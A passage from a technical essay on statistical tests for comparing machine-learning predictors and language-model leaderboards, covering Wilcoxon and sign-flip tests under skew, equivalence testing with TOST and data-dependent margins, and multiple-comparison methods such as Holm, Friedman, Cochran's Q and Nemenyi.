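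Urbano writes that the Wilcoxon test is formally a test of the median, but that also depends on symmetry. If D is −0.1 or +0.3 with equal probability, the signs are balanced, but every positive difference outranks every negative one, so a sample with 50 of each gives z = 4.4. The test also misses some kinds of asymmetry. When D takes the values −0.2, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.3 with equal probability, the sum of two draws is positive exactly half the time, so the Wilcoxon test would not reliably detect the asymmetry even in a huge sample.

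Urbano measured the skewness of D for 53,703 pairs of search systems from the TREC evaluations. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is zero for a symmetric distribution. Its absolute value was above about 0.5 for half the pairs and above about 1.5 for a tenth of them. These values were well above what chance would produce in samples of 50 search topics from symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails. Urbano then simulated skewed differences with a mean of exactly zero, in batches of 100,000 samples, and recorded how often each test rejected at a nominal 5% level.

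| Skewness | Wilcoxon, n = 50 | Wilcoxon, n = 500 | t-test, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 45.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 75.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 99.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

The simulated data have a skewness of 1.5. The t-test does well on them because the central limit theorem has taken effect by n = 500, but this can require a much larger sample when losses are rare, as in the previous section.

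Differences between machine-learning losses are also likely to be skewed. Logarithmic loss can't fall below zero, so a predictor that is already confident and right on an example can reduce its loss only slightly, but a confident wrong answer can produce a very large loss. If one predictor makes more of these errors than the other, D has a long tail on one side. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) reports that when one training setting was changed, the median test loss fell from about 0.220 to 0.003 while the 95th percentile rose from about 4.25 to 6.56. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) compared 30 language-model checkpoints. Among those trained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs), the mean loss and the typical loss ranked the models differently. Both studies describe each model's losses separately rather than D, but small improvements on most examples and large increases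 in loss on a few would produce such figures.

Advice on testing often overlooks that the Wilcoxon test fails when D isn't symmetric. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) suggests the test, among others, for data that may not be normal "or even symmetric". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for numeric scores, partly because it found that the test controlled false rejections well. For its real data, however, it made the null hypothesis true by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item, which also makes D symmetric. This check therefore can't show how the test behaves when the risks are equal and D is skewed. Urbano raises a similar objection to two earlier simulation studies that favoured the Wilcoxon test.

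### Sign-flipping without symmetry

The sign-flipping test of the mean also needs symmetry to be exact, but it becomes more accurate as n grows. If E[D] = 0, the sum of the differences and the randomly flipped sums both have mean zero, even if D is skewed. The variance of the flipped sums is the sum of the squared differences, which estimates the true variance well when n is large. Both distributions also approach the normal, so they end up nearly the same.

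Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove this for independent differences with finite variances, under a condition that limits the influence of extreme values. The differences may be strongly skewed and need not have equal variances. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves a similar result for a regression problem and states explicitly the main requirement, which is that each contribution's share of the total variance must shrink to zero as the sample grows. It also notes that dividing the sum by its estimated standard error before flipping would not change the p-value, because the sum of squares is the same for every pattern of signs.

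Small samples lack this protection. In the previous section's example of a rare loss, the two predictors have equal risk, but 39% of samples of ten contain only negative differences. Each of those samples gives a sign-flip p-value of 2/1024, so the test wrongly favours A at least as often as the t-test does. *From Zero to Hero* prefers sign-flipping to the Wilcoxon test partly because the latter assumes symmetry. That is reasonable for large samples, but with few examples both tests rely on symmetry.

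Sign-flipping is therefore a real improvement on the t-test when there is a reason to believe in symmetry, as there is for two runs of the same model. It then remains exact with ten examples, very heavy tails or variances that differ between examples. When the only hypothesis is equal risk, it is roughly as trustworthy as the t-test. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared the two approaches, using a normal approximation in place of Student's distribution, but checked their false rejections only on data that were symmetric about zero, so its check can't show which copes better with skew. (If the examples come in related groups, the flips must apply to whole groups, as a later section explains.)

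### Power when the tests agree on the question

If D is symmetric about some centre, all of these tests assess whether that centre is zero, so they can be compared by how many examples each needs to reach the same power. The usual measure is Pitman efficiency, which Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013) define in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* as a ratio of sample sizes. If a t-test with 95 examples has the same power as a Wilcoxon test with 100, the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 0.95. Pitman efficiency is the limit of this ratio as the sample size grows and the effect shrinks towards zero.

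For a distribution with density f, centred at zero with variance σ², the sign test has efficiency 4σ²f(0)² relative to the t-test, and the Wilcoxon test has efficiency 12σ²(∫f²)². In large samples, the sign-flip test of the mean is as efficient as the t-test.

| Shape of D | Sign test | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Parabola | 0.45 | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.955 |
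| Double exponential (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864, so using it is equivalent to discarding at most 13.6% of the examples. The worst case is when the differences have a parabolic density. For normal differences, the loss is about one example in 22, according to *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022). When the tails are heavy, the Wilcoxon test's advantage has no upper limit. Hallin and colleagues add that the comparison makes sense only where the t-test is valid, which requires a finite variance.

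This well-known bound is a weaker reassurance for comparing predictors than it appears. It assumes that D is symmetric and that B's advantage adds the same constant to every difference. A new model more often improves a lot on some examples and leaves the rest alone. *Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) analyses a case like this. Most differences are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small fraction have mean μ and standard deviation τ instead. The Wilcoxon test's efficiency is then

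3 [2Φ(μ / √(1 + τ²)) − 1]² / μ²

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With μ = 1 and τ = 0 this is 1.4, so the Wilcoxon test needs fewer examples. With μ = 3 and τ = 1 it is only 0.31, well below the supposed minimum, because ranking discards how large the few big improvements are.

The sign test can do much worse than in the table. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi (2003), in *A Note on the Effect of Skewness, Kurtosis, and Shifting*, point out that if half the values are −1 and half are +1, shifting them all by less than 1 changes no signs, so the sign test can't detect the shift. The test does best when many differences lie close to zero, because a small shift then changes many signs.

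They also simulated a strongly skewed distribution with a long right tail. With 20 observations and a shift of half a standard deviation towards the tail, the sign test detected the shift 95% of the time and the t-test 82%. When the shift was equally large but away from the tail, the sign test detected it 60% of the time and the t-test 70%. The t-test's lead in the second case is partly spurious, because at a nominal level of 5.8% it rejected a true null hypothesis in that direction 11.9% of the time. In these simulations, each test also started from its own true null hypothesis, about the median for the sign test and about the mean for the t-test. A loss comparison tests both against zero, but such a distribution can't have both its median and its mean at zero, so one test may reject more often without being better at detecting a difference.

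### Choosing a test for a decision

For testing whether two predictors have equal risk, the t-test or the sign-flip test of the mean is suitable if there are many examples and no sign that a few dominate the mean. Otherwise, an interval based on a known bound is safer.

The sign test suits decisions in which only the winner on each example counts. A person who sees two translations side by side and keeps the better one gains nothing extra when a predictor wins by a wide margin. The test also suits losses such as a grader's marks from 1 to 5, if a step from 1 to 2 is not comparable with a step from 4 to 5. For right-or-wrong scores, the predictor that wins on more examples also has the lower mean loss, so the exact McNemar test covers both comparisons.

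Urbano concludes that researchers who evaluate search systems should stop using the Wilcoxon test. That seems right for comparing average scores, since the test's error grows with more data. The test is still useful when the null hypothesis is that two predictors are interchangeable, for example when an engineer moves a model with randomized outputs to new hardware and wants to know whether anything changed. The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests are both exact in this case. A rejection is evidence that something changed, but not that the risk went up or down.

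The analyst should make this choice before looking at the results. On the hundred invented examples, someone who ran all the tests and reported only one could claim a significant win for either predictor.

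## From "no significant difference" to "equally good": equivalence tests

A large p-value does not establish that two predictors are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation would miss almost any difference between a compressed language model and the original.

Kotawala's leaderboard data include three pairs of language models whose accuracies differ by about 0.1 percentage points. The intervals in the last column are computed from the counts, using a normal approximation and assuming the questions are independent.

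| Pair | Questions | Each model alone right | Gap (points) | Exact McNemar p | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B on Winogrande | 1,267 | 121 and 120 | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.9 to 2.1 |
| Ranks 6 and 7 on MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,449 and 1,439 | 0.08 | 0.87 | −0.7 to 0.8 |
| Ranks 3 and 4 on MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 32 and 20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

The pair with the smallest p-value provides the strongest evidence of near-equality, and the pair with the largest provides the weakest, because its true gap could still be about two points in either direction. A p-value depends on the gap divided by its standard error, so a large p-value can result from a small gap or a large standard error.

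Conversely, a big enough test set makes even a trivial difference significant. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compared two classifiers on a hepatitis data set by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The average accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the cross-validation results, but with all 100 it was 0.048, just below the usual threshold.

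### The smallest difference a test can detect

An analyst can calculate in advance how large a true difference must be for the test to detect it with a chosen power. At a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the smallest such difference is

(1.96 + 0.84) σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of D. The true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the rejection threshold of 1.96 for the average to cross it 80% of the time. With the spread of the invented data, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.19 for 10 examples and 0.056 for 100. Detecting a difference of 0.001 would take about 314,000 examples.

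Kotawala solves the same formula for the number of questions, N* = (2.80 σ / gap)², with the gap taken from the leaderboard. The resolution ratio is the actual number of questions divided by N*, and Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the ratio is below 1.

The 11 unresolved pairs out of 40 on the Open LLM Leaderboard come from comparing five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests. All 7 pairs with gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were 4 of the 10 with gaps between 2 and 5 points, but none of the 23 with larger gaps. Adjusting for the number of comparisons raises the total to 14. On MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs rises from 4 to 6 out of 9 after allowing for the tendency of questions on one subject to favour the same model. One of the two additional pairs has a gap of 6.6 points. Resolving it would take 433 questions if they were independent, but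 about 13,600 after this correction.

To check the formula, Kotawala repeatedly drew N* questions from the real results for three pairs, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the sample size from a calculator for unpaired tests by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the paired test needs 1,028 questions, but three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala tried give 515 when used this way.

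For a single pair, the resolution ratio contains the same information as the p-value. It equals (t/2.80)², so a ratio of at least 1 means a p-value of about 0.005 or less. The hundred invented examples give p = 0.009 and a ratio of 0.92, so B's advantage is significant but counts as unresolved. Kotawala acknowledges this, and also that a low ratio neither overturns a significant result nor establishes equality. All three pairs in the table above are unresolved, although the data limit the gap to 0.2 points for one pair and to about two points for another.

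A non-significant result combined with a small detectable difference is not enough to establish equivalence. A non-significant average difference can be almost 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the 90% interval around it extends another 1.64. The interval can therefore reach almost 3.6 standard errors from zero, beyond the detectable difference of 2.80.

### Two one-sided tests

To show that two predictors are nearly equal, the analyst makes a substantial difference the null hypothesis. With an equivalence margin Δ, the null hypothesis is that E[D] is at least Δ away from zero, and rejecting it supports equivalence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST, and dates from work by the statistician Donald Schuirmann in the 1980s. It uses two statistics:

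t_L = (D̄ + Δ) / (s/√n)

t_U = (Δ − D̄) / (s/√n)

A large t_L is evidence against E[D] ≤ −Δ, the hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin. A large t_U is evidence against E[D] ≥ Δ, the hypothesis that B is better by at least the margin. The analyst claims equivalence only if both one-sided tests reject at 0.05. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains, the larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

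The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. E[D] cannot be both below −Δ and above Δ, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time. The rule is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and Δ, because that interval leaves out 5% on each side.

| Margin 0.10 | 10 examples | 100 examples |
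|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for E[D] | −0.07 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| t_L and its p-value | 2.31, 0.023 | 7.65, below 0.001 |
| t_U and its p-value | 0.69, 0.25 | 2.28, 0.012 |
| Equivalence | not shown | shown |

With 10 examples and this much spread, the test could not have shown equivalence even if the average difference had been zero, because the interval extends 0.12 on each side. With 100 examples, the predictors differ significantly and are also equivalent. These results are compatible because B has the lower risk, but by less than 0.10.

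The same combination occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) gave language models matching puzzles in English and Korean. For four models, McNemar's test found a difference in accuracy between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and TOST showed they were within a margin of 10 points. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two models on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero and lies inside the margin.

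Someone who wants to replace A with a cheaper B needs only t_L, because it does not matter if B is much better. This is a non-inferiority test. The ten invented examples pass it with a margin of 0.10, if we trust the t-test on so few examples.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data when the margin is small. If the two risks are exactly equal, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors for TOST to succeed 80% of the time. When exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of questions, this requires about 17,000 questions for a margin of 1 percentage point and 4,300 for a margin of 2. If the risks differ slightly, the test needs more questions.

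### Equivalence tests with fewer assumptions

The t-based version can wrongly declare equivalence when the sample misses rare large losses. Suppose that on 98% of examples D averages zero and stays within 0.001 of it, and on the other 2% D equals 1. Then E[D] is 0.02, so the predictors are not equivalent within a margin of 0.02. But 13% of samples of 100 contain none of the large differences. In those samples the interval is narrow and close to zero, and TOST declares equivalence. This is a serious risk for compressed models, which might match the original on almost every question and fail badly on a few.

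A safer method is to conclude equivalence only if an interval with guaranteed coverage for bounded losses lies inside the margin, but this requires a larger sample. If the invented data kept the same proportions as n grew, showing equivalence within 0.10 would take about 55 examples with the t interval, 690 with Maurer and Pontil's and 2,800 with Hoeffding's.

When two models are scored right or wrong and never disagree in the sample, a simpler guaranteed bound comes from the rate of disagreement, which the gap in accuracy cannot exceed. If the models disagreed on 3% of the population, a sample of 100 questions would contain no disagreements almost 5% of the time. So 100 questions without a disagreement support equivalence within 3 points, but not within 1. The t interval is misleading here because it has zero width and would imply equivalence within any margin.

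The analyst can also build TOST from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, by adding Δ to every difference and testing whether the results tend to be positive, then subtracting Δ from every difference and testing whether the results tend to be negative. This version still requires D to be symmetric. In the hundred invented examples, where it is not, the observed mean difference of 0.054 is outside a margin of 0.05, yet both Wilcoxon tests reject, and the larger p-value is 0.007. Subtracting 0.05 leaves the ranks and signs unchanged, with 80 negative differences and 20 positive ones, and the ranks do not reflect how large the 20 are.

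Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025), in *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, use a Wilcoxon TOST to compare neural networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. As they describe it, they rank the original differences instead of the shifted ones. This is an error, but it makes equivalence harder to show.

They also treat a failure to show equivalence as evidence of a difference. For one equation, the sample median difference in error was −0.015 percentage points, well inside their margin of 0.04, but one of the two tests gave p = 0.82. They classed the networks as not equivalent, presumed that the true median lay outside the margin, and used the sign of the sample median to decide which network was better. They should have concluded that the equivalence test was inconclusive.

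### Justifying a margin

The best way to justify a margin is to derive it from the decision the test will inform. If B costs 0.02 less per use to run than A, in the same units as the loss, then replacing A with B is worthwhile as long as B's risk exceeds A's by less than 0.02, so 0.02 is the natural margin.

Researchers often lack such figures and use the spread of the scores instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. The study of audio ratings defends its margin of 0.25 as stricter than the 0.44 allowed by a rule of thumb of half a standard deviation. These arguments are weak because the standard deviation measures how much scores vary, not how much a difference matters. Adding some very easy and very hard questions to a test would widen the margin, even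 though people would be no more tolerant of errors. A better argument in the translation study is that 3 points is less than the typical disagreement between human annotators.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their components. With a margin of 0.02 in average loss, 5 of the 10 pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all of them were. The paper also includes a model with a different kind of router to check that the test can find non-equivalence. The 90% interval for this model's difference was −0.041 to −0.025, which is not inside a margin of 0.03 but is inside 0.05, the widest margin the paper reports, so the check would have failed with that margin.

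In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate answers from ten models. Among the eight models with similar scores, they report that all 28 pairs were equivalent within 5 points and 24 within 3. They describe the 5-point margin as pre-specified, but they justify it as small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points that the study itself found between these models and the other two. The gap to other models has no bearing on whether a 5-point difference matters to a user. The results also don't fit the unpaired test they name. With the paper's own confidence intervals, that test would give a 90% interval of roughly −1 to 6.6 points for the difference between Llama and ChatGPT, which extends beyond the 5-point margin. A paired analysis could have given the reported result, because the models' scores were highly correlated.

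Wei and colleagues set their margin to a fifth of the smallest error that the baseline network made on any test case, which they consider more objective than choosing a number. But the margin then depends on a single lucky prediction and on the number of test cases, because adding cases can lower the smallest error but never raise it.

An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always make the test succeed. The ten invented examples give an interval of −0.07 to 0.18, so a margin of 0.20 would give "significant evidence of equivalence". We can still reasonably conclude from the interval that the risks differ by less than 0.20, but calling them "equivalent" is misleading because readers will assume that somebody had a reason to regard 0.20 as negligible.

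### Reporting a margin instead of a verdict

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest margin at which an equivalence test of level α would have succeeded, instead of fixing a margin in advance. For the hundred invented examples and α = 0.05, this margin is 0.087, the upper end of the 90% interval before rounding. Over repeated samples, the true difference is guaranteed to be smaller than the reported margin at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that the particular margin of 0.087 has a 95% probability of being right.

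Koobs and Koning argue that such a bound is more useful for decisions than a yes-or-no answer. If the harm from a wrong choice never falls as the true difference grows, then with probability at least 95% the actual harm is no greater than it would be if the difference equalled the reported margin. This holds for any decision, including one made after seeing the data. For example, a firm that will use a predictor 10,000 times can plan on losing at most about 870 units, in expectation, by picking the worse one. A test with a fixed margin is sufficient only if the harm jumps at that margin and is otherwise constant. They suspect that this is rare, because people would otherwise find margins easier to choose.

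The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes α in advance. It no longer holds if the analyst looks at the margins for several levels and then picks an attractive combination of margin and level, such as a narrow margin at 20% or a wide one at 1%. Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow this choice. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against that hypothesis. An ordinary 5% test becomes an e-value if we set its value to 20 when it rejects and 0 when it does not.

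For every possible margin Δ, the analyst calculates an e-value against the hypothesis that E[D] is at least Δ away from zero. The reported margin for level α is the smallest Δ whose e-value reaches 1/α. If D̄ is normal with a known standard error SE, one of their e-values simplifies to

e(Δ) = exp(Δ² / 2SE²) / cosh(D̄Δ / SE²)

The hundred invented examples give these margins:

| Level α | Margin if α is fixed in advance | Margin if α may be chosen afterwards |
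|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.071 | 0.114 |
| 5% | 0.087 | 0.123 |
| 1% | 0.102 | 0.132 |

The freedom to choose α afterwards therefore widens the 5% margin by about 40%. It also changes the guarantee. The actual probability of error given the chosen level, divided by that level, is now at most one on average over the analyst's choices. If an analyst reports the 1% margin half the time and the 10% margin otherwise, the guarantee allows the 1% margins to be wrong 2% of the time, provided that the 10% margins are never wrong. A reader who sees only a 1% margin therefore cannot assume that such margins are wrong at most 1% of the time.

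The analyst can also combine evidence from two independent test sets by multiplying their e-values at each margin and reading off a new set of margins. The formula above relies on normality, so it is no safer than the t-test when rare losses matter. But the general method works with any valid e-values, including those for bounded losses, so it can be distribution-free.

Earlier statisticians objected to treating a margin reported in this way as a formal test. Koobs and Koning cite Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson, who point out that the data reject the null hypothesis at the reported margin by construction, and Tie-Hua Ng, who argues that an identical second experiment would reject it only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that this does not matter, because the margin is a bound for use in decisions and not a hypothesis to test. That seems right, but it also means that the method never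 establishes that two predictors are "equally good". Under their proposal, the person who will bear the consequences still has to decide whether a difference of 0.087 is negligible.

### The probability that two predictors are practically equivalent

Benavoli and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to give up significance tests and calculate the probability of equivalence directly. Their Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the mean difference is before the data are seen. The analyst combines the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, then calculates the posterior probability that the difference lies within a region of practical equivalence, which serves the same purpose as the margin. For classifiers, they suggest a region of ±1 percentage point of accuracy and declare two classifiers equivalent if this probability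 exceeds 0.95.

They tried this on every pair of five classifiers on 54 data sets, 540 comparisons in all. These compare training methods, because cross-validation trains each classifier many times. The ordinary test did not reject in 341 cases. The Bayesian method found equivalence in 74 of those and was inconclusive in the other 267. Forty of the 74 came from a single pair, two versions of the same decision-tree method. The ordinary test rejected in the remaining 199 cases. There the Bayesian method found a practical difference in 142, found equivalence in 6 and was inconclusive in 51.

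These results give a strong reason not to read non-significance as equality, but a weaker reason to use Bayesian methods, since TOST also separates equivalence from a lack of evidence. Benavoli and colleagues chose a prior that makes the posterior match the t-test numerically. For two fixed predictors, the posterior for E[D] is then a t distribution centred on D̄ with scale s/√n, and the probability of equivalence is one minus the sum of the two TOST p-values. Requiring a probability above 0.95 is therefore almost the same rule as TOST, but slightly stricter. With a margin of 0.10, the probability is 0.99 for the hundred invented examples and 0.72 for the ten. The advantage of the Bayesian version is that this probability can be interpreted directly. A value of 0.72 is useful to someone who has to choose now, whereas the TOST result is only that equivalence has not been shown.

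That interpretation depends on accepting the prior. Suppose an analyst expects most predictors to be similar, and describes this with a normal prior for E[D] with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. With the ten invented examples, this prior raises the probability of equivalence within 0.10 from 0.72 to about 0.98. But the prior alone gives 0.954, so this analyst could have declared the predictors equivalent without testing either one.

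Benavoli and colleagues found that extreme changes to the prior moved the probabilities by less than 0.04 in a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which treats each data set as one observation. The choice of model mattered more. The signed-rank version gave a probability of 0.91 that one classifier was practically better than a decision tree, while a model that also used the variation within each data set gave 0.46.

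Another objection is that the method does not limit how often it wrongly declares equivalence. If the true difference is just outside the margin, an analyst who keeps adding examples until the posterior probability passes 0.95 will make this error more than 5% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues consider it an advantage that the posterior does not depend on when the analyst planned to stop, but it is one only for readers who want a summary of beliefs rather than a limit on errors. The Bayesian t-test also assumes normal differences, so it does not avoid the problem of rare losses. Analysts who use the method should at least report the prior probability of equivalence beside the posterior one, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the test examples.

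## Testing three or more predictors together

A leaderboard with ten models contains 45 pairs. An analyst who tests every pair at a level of 0.05 will probably find a significant difference even if all ten models are equally good. With four models there are six pairs, and six independent tests would have a 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, chance of at least one false rejection. The actual tests are dependent, because a model that happens to get questions that suit it looks too good in all of its comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one significant difference in 19% of 2,000 runs. With ten models, the figure would be about 60%.

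Statisticians call the chance of at least one false rejection the family-wise error rate. They control it either by making each pairwise test stricter or by starting with a single test of all the predictors.

### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

With m tests, the Bonferroni correction rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. Each true hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of rejection. The chance of rejecting at least one true hypothesis, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most α. This bound doesn't require independence, although Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, repeats an earlier statement that the correction assumes independent hypotheses. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction reduced the family-wise error rate from 19% to 4%.

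Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses that come before it.

For example, Demšar compares a decision-tree program with three tuned versions of itself and gets p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.017, so only one version differs significantly. Holm's procedure compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.05/2, or 0.025, so two versions differ significantly.

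To see why the larger thresholds are safe, suppose that m₀ of the hypotheses are true. At most m − m₀ false ones can come before the first true one, so the threshold for that true hypothesis is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value of α/m₀ or less is at most α.

Both corrections work with p-values from any valid test, including the exact McNemar test. They make a non-significant result even weaker evidence that two predictors perform equally well. For example, with 15 pairs, a p-value of 0.01 is not significant under Bonferroni.

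### The Friedman test

The Friedman test compares all k predictors at once. On each of n examples, the analyst ranks the predictors by loss, from 1 for the lowest to k for the highest, and gives tied predictors the average of their ranks. The analyst then calculates each predictor's mean rank R̄ⱼ.

The null hypothesis is that the predictors are interchangeable, which makes every ordering equally likely on each example. Without ties, each rank then has mean (k + 1)/2 and variance (k² − 1)/12. The squared deviations of the k mean ranks from (k + 1)/2 therefore add up, on average, to k(k² − 1)/(12n). The test statistic rescales their sum so that its average is k − 1:

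χ²_F = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × Σⱼ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

For large n, this approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar's rule of thumb is to use the approximation with more than ten rows and more than five predictors, and exact tables otherwise. Demšar also prefers a less conservative version, due to Iman and Davenport, which converts the statistic to

F = (n − 1)χ²_F / (n(k − 1) − χ²_F)

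and compares it with an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

With two predictors, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test. In the hundred invented examples, A wins 80 times, so the mean ranks are 1.2 and 1.8 and χ²_F is 36. This is the square of the sign test's result, in which 80 wins is six standard deviations above the expected 50. Like the sign test, the Friedman test does not compare risks, so a rejection does not establish that the risks differ, however many predictors there are.

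### Cochran's Q for right-or-wrong scores

When each answer is right or wrong, most of the ranks are tied, and the Friedman statistic with a correction for ties becomes Cochran's Q. Let Cⱼ be the number of examples that predictor j gets right, N the total of these counts, and Rᵢ the number of predictors that are right on example i. Then

Q = k(k − 1) Σⱼ (Cⱼ − N/k)² / Σᵢ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

In the documentation of NAG, a numerical software library, the null hypothesis is that every predictor has the same chance of success on any given example. Under this hypothesis, if two of three predictors are right on an example, each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to be the pair that was right. For large n, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

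Suppose that three predictors answer ten questions as follows.

| Questions | A | B | C | R | R(3 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | right | wrong | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 2 |
| **Total right** | 8 | 6 | 2 | | |

The average total is 16/3, and the squared deviations from it sum to 18.67, so Q = 6 × 18.67 / 20 = 5.6. With two degrees of freedom, p is about 0.06. The test therefore finds no significant difference among the predictors at the 0.05 level, even though one has eight right answers and another has two.

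The exact p-value is slightly larger, at 0.08. Under the null hypothesis, each question has three equally likely patterns, which makes 59,049 possible tables, and 4,716 of them give a Q of at least 5.6. NAG considers the approximation reasonable with more than about 25 scores and more than five examples, not counting examples on which all the predictors agree. The ten questions meet this standard, but *cochran q test*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program SimFIT, calls for at least four predictors, and this comparison has three.

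Examples that every predictor gets right, or that every predictor gets wrong, do not change Q, just as they do not change the result of McNemar's test. Tate and Brown, in *Note on the Cochran Q test*, say that the most common mistake in other accounts of the test is to overlook this.

With three or more predictors, the test can reject more often than its nominal level even when all of them are equally accurate. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and C is equally accurate but right on different questions. In large samples, a nominal 5% test then rejects about 8% of the time. With ten equally accurate predictors in two groups of identical copies, it rejects about 17% of the time. Real leaderboards often include several versions of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes, so a rejection near the threshold deserves some suspicion.

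### Which predictor differs?

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not identify which predictor is better or worse, as Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) point out in *The Model Confidence Set*.

A common follow-up, the Nemenyi test, compares mean ranks. If all the predictors are interchangeable, the difference between two mean ranks has variance k(k + 1)/(6n). The test declares two predictors different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical difference

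CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6n))

At the 0.05 level, q is 1.96 for two predictors, 2.34 for three and 2.85 for six. It increases with the number of predictors to allow for the larger number of pairs.

The Nemenyi test compares mean ranks, so its result for two predictors, A and B, can depend on which other predictors are included. Suppose that A and B each have the lower loss on 50 of 100 examples, so that the sign test gives p = 1. A third predictor, C, ranks second whenever B beats A and last whenever A beats B. The mean ranks are then 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for C, and the critical difference is 0.33. With C included, the Nemenyi test finds B significantly better than A, although the losses of A and B have not changed.

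Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how this could happen in practice. A researcher compares a new algorithm with an old rival and includes several weaker variants of the new one. When the rival wins, it is one rank ahead of the new algorithm. When the new algorithm wins, all its variants may also beat the rival, putting it several ranks behind. Including the variants therefore makes the new algorithm look better by mean rank.

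Including other predictors can also make the mean-rank test miss a difference. In one of their simulations with 20 data sets, B usually beats A, and three much better algorithms beat both. The sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, and the mean-rank test less than 5%. The three extra algorithms leave the gap between A's and B's ranks unchanged but make the critical difference √5 times as large.

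They also compared seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. Whether naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes differed significantly depended on which other classifiers they included. When they included two of the other five, the difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 regardless of the choice.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend pairwise sign or Wilcoxon tests with a correction such as Holm's. These tests are better than comparing mean ranks, but paired t-tests or sign-flip tests are more suitable for comparing risks. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so the analyst need not run a Friedman test first.

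### When each row is a whole data set

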